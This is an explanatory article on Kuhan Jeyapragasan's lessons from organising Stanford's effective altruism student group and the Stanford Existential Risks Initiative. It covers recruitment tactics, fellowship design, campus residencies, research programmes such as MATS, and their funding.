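# Kuhan Jeyapragasan's lessons from running Stanford Effective Altruism and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative

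## The student group before 2019 and why he took it over

Kuhan Jeyapragasan ran Stanford University's effective altruism student group from 2019, and in 2020 he helped start the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university programme. He had come to Stanford in 2015 planning to become a doctor, and he left in 2020 with a master's degree in mathematics and computer science. Within about two years after he took over, the student group had become one of the largest of its kind, and organisers elsewhere wanted to know how it had grown.

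Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways to do the most good, and then act on what they find. According to the Daily Herald, the philosopher William MacAskill and others coined the name in 2011, when they founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), but the idea goes back to a 1972 article by Peter Singer. Singer asked his readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Most people agree that they should wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer argued that children all over the world are in much the same position, and that people buy new clothes with money that could help those children.

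Members draw different conclusions from that idea. Many work on global poverty or the treatment of farmed animals. Others are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists tend to worry about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation would never recover. The usual examples are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI.

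Community building is the movement's name for work that brings people into effective altruism and helps them act on it. Much of this work happens at universities, where the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports student groups with advice and money. *CEA's 2019 annual review* described the aim as giving people a place to explore how the ideas apply to their careers, research or donations. Groups run discussions, talks, dinners and reading courses, and give career advice. The Stanford group now offers all of these, according to Cardinal Service's *Stanford Effective Altruism*, a page on the university's public service site.

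Jeyapragasan has given two main accounts of his time as an organiser. On 20 August 2021, after two years of running the group, he published a long forum post of advice. He also gave an hour-long interview to Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, released on 21 September 2022 as 80k After Hours' *Kuhan Jeyapragasan on effective altruism university groups* (2022). They probably recorded it in late May or early June 2022. Wiblin refers to an essay from "a couple of weeks ago", Hawking's *Bad omens in current community building* (2022), which dates from 12 May. He also mentions having seen a survey of New York University students the week before, and its results appeared on 19 May. Jeyapragasan's remarks about "now" therefore probably describe that spring.

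### The group he found in 2016

Jeyapragasan wrote in the forum post that for a few years before 2019, Stanford EA effectively had one organiser, a student named Jake McKinnon. The group held occasional talks and a weekly discussion that few people attended. It gained no new committed members in those years.

The group had once been livelier. Richard (2015), in *Stanford EA History and Lessons Learned*, recalled that attendance never rose above four in the first year and that the group spent more than two years trying to get official approval from the university. By the summer of 2015, though, 20 to 25 people were coming regularly and the group met twice a week. Richard expected the next trouble to come when the original members graduated. He seems to have been right, since Jeyapragasan later counted Stanford among the successful groups that had nearly died. This history matters for drawing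 lessons from the growth after 2019, which started from a low point but at a university where the same kind of group had already drawn a steady crowd.

Richard also said that about a quarter of the regulars in 2015 had seen notices on the movement's own forum or on the meetup list of LessWrong, a rationality website that shares many readers with the forum. Pitches to relevant classes and student societies worked too, but cold emails brought in only one person. A group that recruits this way will include many people who have already read about the movement's ideas, and its discussions will probably be at their level. The topic of one meeting in September 2014 was a checklist of rationality habits.

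Jeyapragasan had done very little of the reading. He spent his first year in pre-medical classes but kept suspecting that medicine was not the best way for him to help people. By the summer of 2016, he had no idea what to major in. He searched Google for something like "most impactful careers" and found the 80,000 Hours website. "This is exactly what I've been looking for," he remembered thinking. He liked the idea that if every human life has equal value, and if other beings that can feel also count, then a person ought to work out what follows and live consistently with it.

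So he went to a few meetings of Stanford EA. Then he stayed away for about three years.

He gave 80,000 Hours several reasons. The discussions moved fast, and although he could more or less follow them, he felt out of place and somewhat intimidated by how much he didn't know. He had read one career guide and did not know what a randomised controlled trial was. He thought it was perhaps more important that the meetings did nothing to help him work out how he personally could do the most good. They were also on Sunday afternoons, when he had homework due the next day, so he always had an excuse not to go. Wiblin, who had visited the group a handful of times, remembered it similarly, as very intelligent people discussing cutting-edge ideas and "not the median university group".

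This is one person's memory of events six years earlier, and it's not unusual for a seminar to suit a newcomer badly. Richard estimated that even in the good period, only a fifth to a quarter of the people who came once became regulars. But the two main complaints call for different remedies, since easier discussions would have made Jeyapragasan more comfortable and still left him without a career plan. When he took over, he focused mostly on the second problem. He wanted members to leave with better summer plans, some career options, their own view of which problems matter most, and people to talk to about all of it. He also wanted them to make lasting friends.

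He wanted to keep the rigour, along with what he called a culture of respectful disagreement. His model was Aumann's agreement theorem, a result from game theory. It concerns two people who start from the same prior probabilities and then receive different information. If their resulting estimates of some event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on, then the estimates must be equal.

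Jeyapragasan applied the theorem loosely, extending it from beliefs to values. He reasoned that if two members both want to do the most good but disagree about which cause comes first, they should be able to trace the disagreement to something one of them has observed, or to a difference in their values or starting assumptions. Real students do not meet the theorem's conditions, and it does not guarantee that people with different starting points will ever agree. Looking for the source of a disagreement still has some value as a habit, because it gives each side a reason to be curious about why the other thinks as they do.

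### How he came to run it

Wiblin estimated that student groups lose a quarter to a third of their members every year. McKinnon had less than a year left at Stanford when he began to look seriously for successors. He spent a lot of time with a few people, including Jeyapragasan, who were interested but not yet very involved. They talked, often over dinner and several times a week, about the ideas and the good that an organiser could do. McKinnon later said his biggest regret about college was not starting this sooner.

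Luck also played a part. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) invited group organisers to a retreat in 2019, and Jeyapragasan got a place only because another Stanford member could not go. This was almost certainly the January retreat for American group leaders. *CEA update, June 2019* (2019) credited that retreat with several strong grant applications from attendees.

The grants were Community Building Grants, which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had begun making in 2018 to pay people to organise local groups. According to CEA's *EA Community Building Grants* (2019), they typically ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, and CEA particularly emphasised groups that wanted to move from volunteers to full-time, paid organisers. In the first year, CEA (2018) gave equal weight to applicants' general ability, their understanding of effective altruism and community building, and their group's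 potential.

Jeyapragasan had planned to work as a teaching assistant during his master's degree. He thought a grant to organise Stanford EA would be a far better use of his time, so he applied, and CEA agreed to pay him for 20 hours a week from September 2019. He remembered hearing of the decision in about April that year, which fits the timetable in the *EA Groups Newsletter* (2019), where CEA promised all decisions by 1 April.

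He had applied at a good time. CEA gave out ten grants worth $463,000 in that spring round. By October it had raised its standards for new applicants, and it expected to offer only $50,000 to $100,000 in new grants over the rest of the year.

It is hard to say how much difference the grant made. Jeyapragasan estimated that he spent about 40 hours a week on effective altruism, twice what CEA paid for, so money was not his only motive. But few students can give even 20 hours a week to a club without pay, and he listed the grant among the advantages that other organisers might lack. The grant also led him to see organising as a possible career, which he had not considered when he applied.

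A conversation at Stanford in 2019 about the value of university groups also influenced him. In a later comment under his forum name, kuhanj, in *All of kuhanj's Comments + Replies*, he thanked someone called Will, very probably MacAskill, for the conversation and wrote that it played an important role in his decision to prioritize this work for the next several years.

### The case for working at universities

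In 2016, before he had any part in running the group, Jeyapragasan wondered why so few people knew about ideas he found so compelling. He talked about them with friends even while he was skipping the meetings. The argument that stuck with him was that organisers could multiply their impact through other people's careers. A career lasts roughly 80,000 hours (forty hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for forty years), and persuading someone to switch to much more valuable work probably takes far less time than that. An organiser who does this even a few times could therefore do more good than by spending the same hours working on the problems directly.

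He thought universities were the best place to try, because they bring together many caring, able and ambitious people who are still forming their values and choosing what to do with their lives. Many have no firm plans that they would have to give up. They are also "really starved for good advice", he said. His own first year is a fair example.

Jeyapragasan himself included the argument's main condition, which is that the organiser has to change the other person's plans *counterfactually*, meaning that the person would not have made the same change otherwise. If a student would have ended up in the same career anyway, the organiser has at best saved her some time. An organiser cannot observe what a student would otherwise have done, and the students who respond most eagerly to a talk on effective altruism may well be those who would have found it on their own.

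Jeyapragasan found the ideas with a search engine, without help from any group. The career guide, rather than any organiser at Stanford, led him to spend his summers trying out different kinds of research. But he stayed at the edge of the movement for three years, until McKinnon's dinners, a retreat and a grant got him working on it most days.

Wiblin brought up a survey of New York University students, *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA* (Caviola, Morrisey and Lewis, 2022), which found that only 7.4% knew what effective altruism was. It classed 8.8% of the students as highly sympathetic to the movement's ideas, and only 14.5% of these had known about it before the survey. It estimated that about 7.5% of all the students would have been very sympathetic but had never come across it. This is good evidence that an organiser has people left to reach, but much weaker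 evidence that reaching them changes careers. A student who has not heard of the movement at twenty may hear of it at twenty-three, and agreeing with ideas in a questionnaire requires no commitment.

The argument also depends on the new career being better than the old one, so the organiser's judgement about which problems matter most has to be sound. If that judgement is wrong, recruiting spreads the mistake. The change has to last beyond graduation, and the student has to be free to make it. Jeyapragasan acknowledged that money, family circumstances and the position of international students limit what people can do, however persuasive they find the case. The recruits also eventually have to work on the problems themselves, because a chain of people who only recruit each other does no good.

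80,000 Hours, McKinnon, CEA's retreat, CEA's grant and the conversation with Will each helped make Jeyapragasan an organiser. Crediting each with the whole result would count one new organiser as five. A fair estimate of the multiplier has to split the credit among them and include the hours that organisers spend on students who never change anything.

Hawking complained in 2022 that some student groups tried so hard to engage large numbers of newcomers that they drove away the people the movement most needed. Stanford EA had roughly the opposite problem in 2016. Its discussions were demanding and it gave beginners little to do, and it lost Jeyapragasan for three years. It might have lost him permanently if the other Stanford member had been free to attend the retreat.

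## Recruiting students at Stanford, 2019 to 2021

Jeyapragasan spent the summer of 2019 preparing. He told 80,000 Hours that he read about existential risk and how to compare the world's problems, and talked to people who had run successful groups at Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge. The group's first introductory fellowship used Harvard's syllabus, its first careers worksheet was nearly a copy of one from London, and he learned how to run retreats from Yale's handover documents.

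### From the flyer to the board

When term began, he advertised as widely as he could through emails, individual messages and Facebook posts. He wanted anyone who might like effective altruism after hearing it described in one sentence to know that the group existed and how to join. William MacAskill was speaking at Stanford on the same day as a fair for service-oriented societies, so the organisers made flyers and cardboard signs and promoted his talk there.

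From the summer of 2020, the group also had its own introductory talk. Jeyapragasan and another organiser, Mauricio, spent a long time adapting it for students from a talk he admired by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. They first offered it to incoming first-years. In December 2020 Jeyapragasan reported that the talk had run twice, with an average of about 50 students, some of them probably from other universities, since he had invited students there too. He judged the talk by how many people then signed up for the introductory fellowship. By August 2021 he was giving it every quarter (Stanford's teaching year has three main terms, called quarters) and offering everyone who came a one-to-one conversation.

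The introductory fellowship is an unpaid weekly course of readings and discussion for newcomers, called fellows. Organisers followed it with one-to-one conversations, especially with the fellows who seemed keenest. Jeyapragasan thought nearly all the turning points in his own involvement had been readings or conversations of this kind. He had understood opportunity cost in the abstract, but it became much more vivid when he heard members use it to choose between careers or to decide how the organisers should spend their few hours together.

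Fellows who wanted to do more could take an in-depth fellowship, join a "sib-fam" (a small social group that mixed new and experienced members) or start helping to organise. The organisers invited them several times, by email after the course, in person, and on social media just before the deadline. Fellows could then join reading groups, take a career-planning course and have more one-to-one conversations. The last step was joining the board, whose members ran all of this for the next newcomers. In 2021 Jeyapragasan was also setting up a database to remind organisers to call formerly active members once a quarter.

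He used the number of highly engaged members as a proxy for the good the group was doing. These members plan their careers around doing the most good and are active in the community. He expected each of them to do far more good than someone who merely sympathised, and to help the group grow. The number is practical because an organiser can count these members within a year, but most are still students then, and nobody yet knows what they will do with their careers.

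### One large group or several small ones

The first time Stanford EA ran the introductory fellowship, it put all 15 to 20 fellows in one weekly discussion, with catered food. Only one fellow became more involved afterwards, which Jeyapragasan attributed mostly to that fellow's friendship with an organiser.

He then switched to groups with two to five fellows for each organiser and found that three worked best. Attendance improved and more fellows did the reading. Organisers could respond to each fellow's questions and objections, and fellows made friends with the organisers. From then on, 5 to 10 Stanford fellows regularly said they wanted to get more involved, and 1 to 3 people each quarter became highly engaged organisers.

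This is the clearest before-and-after comparison in his account, and the explanation is plausible. If the large section's one recruit came through a friendship, it makes sense to give every fellow a good chance of making a friend.

It was not a controlled test, though, because a lot changed around the same time. The fellowship moved online in spring 2020 and opened to people outside Stanford. By December 2020 the group had about twice as many active organisers and weekly activities as before the pandemic. It also had less competition. Some first-year members told Jeyapragasan that they had few ways to meet other students outside student organisations. The group had a new talk to bring people in and an in-depth course to keep them, and its organisers had more practice. Any of these changes could have produced more recruits with groups of any size.

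Jeyapragasan did not say how many Stanford students took the later fellowships. One recruit from 15 to 20 fellows is a rate of 5 to 7%. If 40 Stanford students took a later fellowship and two of them became organisers, the rate would still be 5%, and wider advertising would explain the whole increase. The two results also measure slightly different things. It is fairer to compare the one fellow who got more involved with the 1 to 3 new organisers than with the 5 to 10 students who expressed interest, since expressing interest takes little commitment.

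Jamie Harris, who had experience with an online course for animal advocates, asked in the comments on the post for more detail on attendance and retention. He worried that one person dropping out of a group of three would demoralise the others. Jeyapragasan did not post any figures in reply.

Small groups also take more of organisers' time. At three fellows each, 18 fellows need six discussions a week instead of one, so a student group with a single organiser would struggle to copy the model. Some newer programmes seem to use larger groups. SarahBluhm (2026) reported in *College students* that Princeton's online summer fellowship had over 130 sign-ups, with 10 facilitators running 14 groups. If everyone who signed up took part, that would be about nine fellows per group.

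### Careers, donations and weekly commitments

Jeyapragasan found students much more receptive to messages about careers than to requests to give money to charity, which effective altruism was well known for. When he advertised the introductory fellowship, mentioning career planning and mentorship seemed to bring in the most sign-ups.

He suggested three reasons. Many students have little money, or feel they do. Talking about donations also leads to arguments about how rich people got their wealth, who should decide where it goes, and whether charity only patches up a system that needs reform. He thought the most important reason was probably that students badly want career advice.

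Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, agreed in the comments that a career-focused pitch seemed the most attractive, and said this was part of why he had helped start the organisation. Neither man had run a proper comparison, but some students who visited the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) in 2021 tried one. They recruited under three different names, including Penn Impactful Careers, could not tell which worked best, and settled on ordinary effective altruism branding. The advantage of career messages may vary from campus to campus, or be too small to detect in a few days of recruiting at a table.

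Jeyapragasan also concluded that recurring programmes keep people much better than single events do. His evidence was that the group, after its unproductive years, gained a couple of committed members each quarter once it started the fellowship. But the weekly discussion it had offered before was also a recurring programme. The fellowship added the expectation that each person would do the reading and attend. This fits his own definition, which requires "expected attendance and engagement", and is probably the more useful lesson for an organiser whose weekly meetings are half empty.

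Todd thought single talks could be powerful if organisers followed them up. He said that in the early days he and his colleagues had found many great people by combining talks with one-to-one conversations. He compared running an event to an "o-ring process", in which one faulty part ruins the whole, as a failed seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A talk needs good marketing, logistics and follow-up, and neglecting any of these loses most of the value. He concluded that groups need someone who really cares about every stage.

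In his reply in *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI*, Jeyapragasan mostly agreed. He added that organisers should not be perfectionists, and that they could skip following up with most attendees as long as they did it well with the few who seemed most likely to become very involved. Todd accepted this, but thought organisers should look for the most valuable fifth of the work within each stage without dropping any stage. This approach saves a lot of time, but organisers have to guess correctly after one evening who the promising people are, and in 2016 they might well have overlooked Jeyapragasan.

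### The first weeks of term

In September 2021 Jeyapragasan argued that the two months around the start of the academic year matter more for outreach than all other months combined. New students have free time and are looking for friends and clubs, and their choices often last until they graduate. Organisers also have more time before their own classes get busy. Students start making summer plans early in the year, and those who have already accepted an internship are unlikely to give it up for something they hear about in February.

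His favourite example was Stanford's a cappella groups, which had once recruited him. They advertise during orientation for new students, hold auditions in the first week, and finish with a day or a weekend of intense socialising. Together, they persuade nearly 100 students a year to sing for six or more hours a week, before those students have had much chance to look at anything else.

He also pointed out that most of Stanford EA's highly involved members had joined in the autumn of their first or second year. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a group that does most of its advertising in the autumn will gain most of its members then, even if students are just as open to the idea in spring. The practical reasons for recruiting in autumn are still good, and some groups now start even earlier. Yale's group advertised an online fellowship for the summer of 2025, and the Princeton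 course with over 130 sign-ups is for students who have not yet arrived on campus.

Stanford's autumn term begins about three weeks later than at most American universities. Jeyapragasan noticed that this left his organisers free just when other groups needed the most help, so in 2021 several of them went to other campuses, mostly in the Ivy League and at MIT. On these visits, which they called residencies, they ran tables in busy places, gave introductory talks and helped with retreats. He thought the visits went quite well but could have been much better planned.

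The best-documented visit was to Penn, where an earlier group had lapsed. Thomas Kwa, a Caltech student, described in *Penn EA Residency Takeaways* (2021) how he and a Stanford student named Sydney spent about 300 hours there over three weeks. They collected some 900 email addresses, mostly by standing at a table, where they got about 20 addresses and one fellowship application an hour. They also had about 20 hour-long conversations with possible organisers and others who had signed up, most of which Sydney held, and then ran a weekend retreat for organisers from the region. Kwa thought the conversations and the retreat were the best use of their time, although they spent more time at the table.

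By November, Penn had six organisers, about 30 people in the introductory course and about 20 at weekly dinners. Kwa estimated that the visit had sped up the group's progress by about four months, but warned that the group could still fold within the year.

The Penn group did die out. Kwa later wrote that there was "basically no Penn EA group", and a local commenter blamed the Omicron wave of COVID-19 for ending the dinners. Three of the organisers had also left the university. Two of them went to look for talented people for the movement on a larger scale, and the third was preparing to work directly on one of the problems it works on. Kwa believed that all three were doing substantially more good than they could have done at Penn. If he is right, the visit may have succeeded in finding people even though it failed to build a lasting group. But he also thought that he, Sydney and one of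 the departed organisers had been wrong to stop thinking about Penn, since a weekly call to the remaining students would have taken little effort.

Ashley Lin, one of the three who left, warned other organisers against concluding too much from Penn's early success. Lin already knew Sydney and was on a gap year with 20 hours a week to spare. Most other visits did not seem to go as well. Princeton, for instance, got one full-time visitor for a couple of days. Lin thought visits should go ahead only where visitors had already identified a promising local organiser.

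Organisers who knew Stanford's residencies found them useful. In CEA's *Jan 2022 survey of Oxford/Cambridge/Stanford organizers*, full-time organisers rated the residencies an average of 5.5 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 4.2 for CEA's own support. Organisers of younger groups, whom CEA surveyed separately, gave the residencies 6.0. However, some of the full-time organisers were from Stanford and may have been rating their own work or their friends'.

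### Friends and successors

Jeyapragasan thought friendship explained much of the group's success. Many core members were best friends with each other, so working on the group was also a way to spend time together. He encouraged this by setting a regular time and place for a daily lunch, which anyone without other plans could join. Members also worked side by side, online or in person, and paired up to check on each other's goals. A group chat that began with administrative tasks became a chat among friends. Because close groups can become cliques, he advised organisers to invite newer people to the meals.

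He also recommended living together, which had been "incredible" for him, though he added that it isn't always a good idea. Todd was uneasy. He had done it himself and knew it sometimes works well, but he warned of romantic complications and of losing both the boundary between work and private life and friends outside the movement. He suggested doing it for only a year or two.

Jeyapragasan replied that students normally live with friends anyway. He guessed that the benefits usually outweighed the risks, because housemates grow closer, learn a lot about effective altruism and see how committed members live day to day. Todd said he didn't object to students living with friends, but worried about people who live only with other members when the movement is already their main activity outside their studies. He might encourage a newcomer to live with members for a few years, but would encourage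 someone already heavily involved to live with people outside the movement. Todd's advice seems safer, because a student whose home, friends and career plans all depend on one movement will find it hard to say that she has changed her mind about it.

Even groups of friends lose members to graduation, so Jeyapragasan advised every group to find at least one or two committed members who could keep it running, ideally for at least three more years. He passed on a rule from Yale that a group's only president should not be someone about to leave. A president who steps down a year before graduating can stay to advise the next one.

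Stanford soon had trouble following this advice. According to Kwa, the board had nine people in early 2021, but for a while late that year one or two people were basically running the group, and it was in danger of falling apart. Nearly everyone else had graduated, dropped out or moved to other projects in the movement. Kwa knew many of the people involved but said part of his account was rumour. He thought most of them had made good decisions, though some left partly because it was fun to be where everyone else was going. Close friends may work harder for a group but then leave it at the same time.

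### The results and what they cost

In August 2021 Jeyapragasan estimated that about ten people had gone from knowing little about effective altruism to being extremely dedicated to careers based on it. The group had also helped five or more people who were already dedicated. Some of its organisers had co-founded the Stanford Alt. Protein Project, which ran a class on alternatives to animal protein for nearly 100 people. The project also connected three Stanford professors with grants or contacts for research in the field.

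He also thought that perhaps half of the group's most committed members might not have become so committed without it. He didn't explain how he arrived at this estimate. It was probably an impression from knowing them well, which is some evidence, but organisers have an obvious motive to believe that they made a difference.

Jeyapragasan wrote in the post that Stanford EA became one of the largest groups in the movement within a year. When Miranda Zhang, an organiser elsewhere, said she was astounded by the speed, he replied that much of the growth came in the second year, 2020–21. The first year had mostly gone into finding 5 to 10 dedicated core organisers and starting SERI, so an organiser with little to show after two terms may not be behind.

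In an illustrative calculation, Jeyapragasan spent roughly 4,000 hours on effective altruism over two years, working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year. If ten people became dedicated and half of them would not have done so otherwise, he spent about 800 hours, or 1% of a career, for each of the five people whose plans changed.

That calculation leaves out the other organisers. If there were eight of them, each giving five hours a week for 30 weeks a year, they would add 2,400 hours over two years. The calculation also assumes that all five people carry out their plans, although most of them were probably still students or recent graduates. The table shows what happens if only two do. All the added figures are invented for the example.

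| What the calculation includes | Total hours | Changed plans | Hours per changed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeyapragasan's time only | 4,000 | 5 | 800 |
| Eight other organisers as well | 6,400 | 5 | 1,280 |
| The same hours, with two plans carried out | 6,400 | 2 | 3,200 |

Even 3,200 hours is only 4% of a career, so the case for organising depends much less on the exact number of hours than on whether the two people would have changed course anyway and how good their new careers are, which the table leaves out. The table also treats all of Jeyapragasan's 40 hours as spent on these few people, though he spent some of that time on SERI, his own learning and students at other universities.

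He believed that other groups could repeat Stanford's growth and that organisers did not need special talent or much experience. But he acknowledged his advantages. He was paid, he lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many people in the movement could help him, and he had been lucky to find very dedicated and competent co-organisers. The visitors to Penn, another elite university, used many of the same methods, but the group they left behind lasted less than a year.

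Jeyapragasan thought 10 to 20 hours a week was enough for an organiser to run a good introductory fellowship and talk one-to-one with promising members, though working longer had helped him develop new programmes and get other organisers excited. One commenter, who had about six hours a week to run a small group, wondered whether he should spend most of them looking for someone with more time to take over.

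## The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and the path to a research career

After a Stanford EA reading course, a student might want to spend her career reducing existential risk but not know what to do that summer. Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours that the next steps were much less clear than in software, where students can study a standard book on coding interviews, practise on well-known problems and apply for plenty of internships, including some for first- and second-years. The lack of clear next steps was one of the main reasons for starting a summer research programme. He wanted students to be able to try research alongside other beginners, with a mentor who had thought about the problems for longer.

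Jeyapragasan's own experience shows why a trial is useful. He did research for three summers, first on health policy, then in statistics and machine learning, and thought he was fine at it. He realised that research was not right for him only when he began organising and found himself thinking about that work in the shower. A ten-week research programme can therefore help students who never become researchers, because learning early that research doesn't suit them may save them years in the wrong career.

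### How SERI began

In spring 2019, Stanford professors Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards taught a course called "Preventing Human Extinction" for the first time. Luby is an epidemiologist, and Edwards had worked on climate change for thirty years and before that on the role of computers in nuclear war. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), Luby proposed the course in an email to Edwards, whom he had never met. The course covered climate change, nuclear war, uncontrollable AI, and natural or engineered plagues. About 100 students took it in its second year. First-year students could count it towards the required Thinking Matters programme, and Jeyapragasan believed it had the highest enrolment of any class in the programme for two years.

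Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* records a grant of $250,000 to Stanford in December 2019. Professors Luby and Edwards planned to spend it on student research and a speaker series, among other things. These two activities were also SERI's main plans when it opened in May 2020. Luby and Edwards led SERI, which was part of the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), a research centre at the university.

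Accounts differ on how much of this the students did. Stanford EA's *Meet the Team* says Jeyapragasan and the group's members "founded" SERI. The Stanford Daily described an alliance between the effective altruism community and three parts of the university, and called Jeyapragasan a student collaborator who had led some of the work on the summer programme. Two days after publishing the article, the newspaper updated it to clarify that he had designed SERI with others and had not connected the professors with Open Philanthropy. Luby recalled that someone from effective altruism, "maybe Kuhan", had contacted him and Edwards, and that Open Philanthropy had also contacted him.

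The newspaper's version is probably closer to the truth. Its reporter spoke to the people involved within days of the launch. The Stanford EA page is a set of short profiles, some of which still have the placeholder "Alumni Name". Jeyapragasan himself wrote in 2021 that SERI would not have been possible without its faculty directors and Open Philanthropy. The professors brought a popular course, a grant and a place in the university, while the students helped with the design and then did much of the work running the programmes.

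### Ten weeks of research

For the first summer, SERI planned to fund 10 to 20 undergraduate projects with $7,500 each. Applicants had to find a mentor and write a proposal. Scores of students did so, more than SERI could afford to fund. Some wanted to work on nuclear policy or bioengineering, but climate change was the most popular subject. Many of these students had probably cared about their subject before they heard of SERI, so the programme would have had little need to persuade them and would mainly have given them a paid summer and a mentor.

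In 2021 the programme grew to about 70 places. The announcement, *Summer research internship Stanford Existential Risks* (2021), opened it to applicants worldwide. It also said that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was not running its own summer fellowship that year, and that the institute's staff had offered to help SERI instead. Jeyapragasan later wrote that SERI and its partners were running a large majority of the world's internships on existential risk and longtermism in 2021, and acknowledged that this was partly because Oxford's fellowship was not running. Some of the 70 would presumably have applied to Oxford in a normal year, so SERI's programme partly replaced Oxford's.

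AI was still only one of several subjects. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship* features nine projects, including a model of a bird flu outbreak in humans, a study of what people could eat if something blocked out most sunlight, and research on public opinion about nuclear weapons in India. Three were clearly about AI, including one on Chinese policy.

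In a survey, fellows at SERI and at similar programmes in Cambridge and Switzerland rated how much their research skills had improved on a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 meant as much as in a standard academic internship. The average was 5.7. They listed networking, learning to do research and becoming stronger candidates for academic jobs among the most valuable parts of the programmes. Yet on average they felt no more comfortable about pursuing a research project at the end than at the beginning.

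Those answers can be reconciled. Many fellows arrived already very comfortable with research, so their ratings had little room to rise. Others may have become better researchers while discovering how hard the work is. Fellows may also have overestimated how much they had learned, since people who have just given up a summer want to believe it was worthwhile. Ratings from their mentors would have helped show how much they learned. If most of the benefit came from meeting people, organisers might get much of it from a few weekend retreats, at a fraction of the cost of a ten-week programme.

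### The conference

More than 1,000 people from over 50 countries attended SERI's first conference, held online on 17 and 18 April 2021. Speakers included Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the New START nuclear treaty for the United States. According to *Apply to the Stanford Existential Risks Conference April 17*, the aim was to bring together academics and professionals who work on existential risks. Besides talks and panels, the programme included one-to-one meetings so that students could meet possible mentors and employers.

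Jeyapragasan thought the conference did much to inspire the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, which later ran its own summer research programme. Conversations there also led to a series of online talks about careers in American policy. These are better signs of success than the attendance figure, because joining an online event for an hour takes little commitment. But both examples come from the organiser, and the Cambridge initiative's founders may have had other reasons for starting it.

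The conference became more academic over time. Participants could attend the third one, in April 2023, at Stanford or online. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Conference* describes its main subject as how one risk can make another worse. The organisers also planned discussions of the ethics of "radical longtermism", where participants could question one of the ideas that had drawn many of SERI's students to existential risk.

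### Courses for people elsewhere

Meanwhile, when the pandemic forced its introductory fellowship online in spring 2020, the student group let anyone apply. Jeyapragasan thought this took fairly little extra work, since several committed members were willing to lead discussions for an extra hour or two a week. Groups at UCLA, Caltech, Rice and Erasmus University began running the course jointly with Stanford. By December 2020, more than a dozen organisers from other countries had completed it, and a few planned to start their own courses.

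Participants joined from Brazil, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, and some had no local group. The organisers also ran an online reading group on *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential risk. More than half of its members came from outside Stanford, so when attendance fell, there were still enough people for a discussion each week.

The introductory course had 300 participants in one term. Jeyapragasan remembered it as "pretty chaotic", and finding enough discussion leaders was hard. Groups of three had worked best at Stanford, but 300 people would need 100 groups of that size, or 60 groups of five. A student board could not keep that up for long, so it made sense for a permanent organisation with paid staff to take over.

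CEA now offers courses of this kind under the name EA Virtual Programs. Jeyapragasan wrote in August 2021 that Stanford's organisers had run the first global rounds of all these programmes, introducing more than 500 people to the main ideas of effective altruism. In the later interview, he said more modestly that opening the course had been "at least somewhat instrumental" in what followed. According to Stanford EA's alumni page, he and the group's members "incubated" the programmes.

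Somebody would probably have set up a worldwide course before long, since Oxford and Cambridge had also opened courses to outsiders and Yale had run its course with other groups. But running the first rounds was a lot of work, and Stanford's volunteers may have made the programmes available sooner and to more people.

SERI's organisers also worked with the effective altruism group in Cambridge, England, on the curriculum for AI Safety Fundamentals, an online reading course, and helped run it. Some also helped create a similar course on AI governance. Graduates of the technical course knew the main arguments and open questions in AI safety, but few had done any research on it.

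### MATS

The ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, known as SERI MATS, offered that next step. It focused on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In November 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totalling $195,000 for a two-month programme in which students would do alignment research under a mentor. For the second cohort, it recommended $1,008,127. By then the programme also offered talks and workshops, and aimed to introduce its scholars to alignment researchers in Berkeley.

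MATS was more specialised than SERI's summer fellowship. Summer fellows could study bird flu or nuclear diplomacy, and in the first year they had to find their own mentors. MATS scholars all worked on the same problem, and the programme gave them mentors and contacts in the field. MATS was much closer to the software internships Jeyapragasan had in mind, because scholars could meet the people they might later work with.

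Jeyapragasan seems to have played a small part in MATS. Stanford EA's alumni page says that he and the group's members "incubated" it. But when Wiblin asked him in 2022 what SERI did, he described the fellowship, the conference, the course and several collaborations, but not MATS, although Open Philanthropy had funded it under SERI's name about six months earlier. The grant went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate organisation that worked with SERI on the programme. SERI provided its name and a connection to the university, and other people probably ran MATS day to day.

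MATS later became independent and dropped SERI from its name.

As with the student group, it is hard to know what MATS scholars would have done without the program. People who apply to spend two months on alignment research usually already want a job in the field, and mentors choose the applicants who seem most likely to do well. The best comparison would be with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Alumni surveys are a poor substitute, partly because people whose careers went badly may be less likely to reply.

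### One funder and one full-time employee

SERI grew quickly because Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, kept funding it. In January 2021 Open Philanthropy followed its first grant with $1.5 million over two years for student fellowships, research, career development, speakers and faculty support. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative General Support* records later funding of $630,000.

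The summer fellowship had its own grants, which went through BERI. Open Philanthropy provided $210,000 for stipends in March 2021. At the 2020 rate of $7,500, this would have paid for 28 people, so SERI must have found other money for the rest of its 70 fellows or paid lower stipends. Open Philanthropy gave another $400,000 in June 2022 (*Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)*). Excluding funding for MATS, these grants and the one from 2019 come to $2.99 million.

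By June 2022, Effective Altruism Funds had given SERI $60,000 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given $125,000, according to EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. Open Philanthropy had by then committed at least ten times their combined total.

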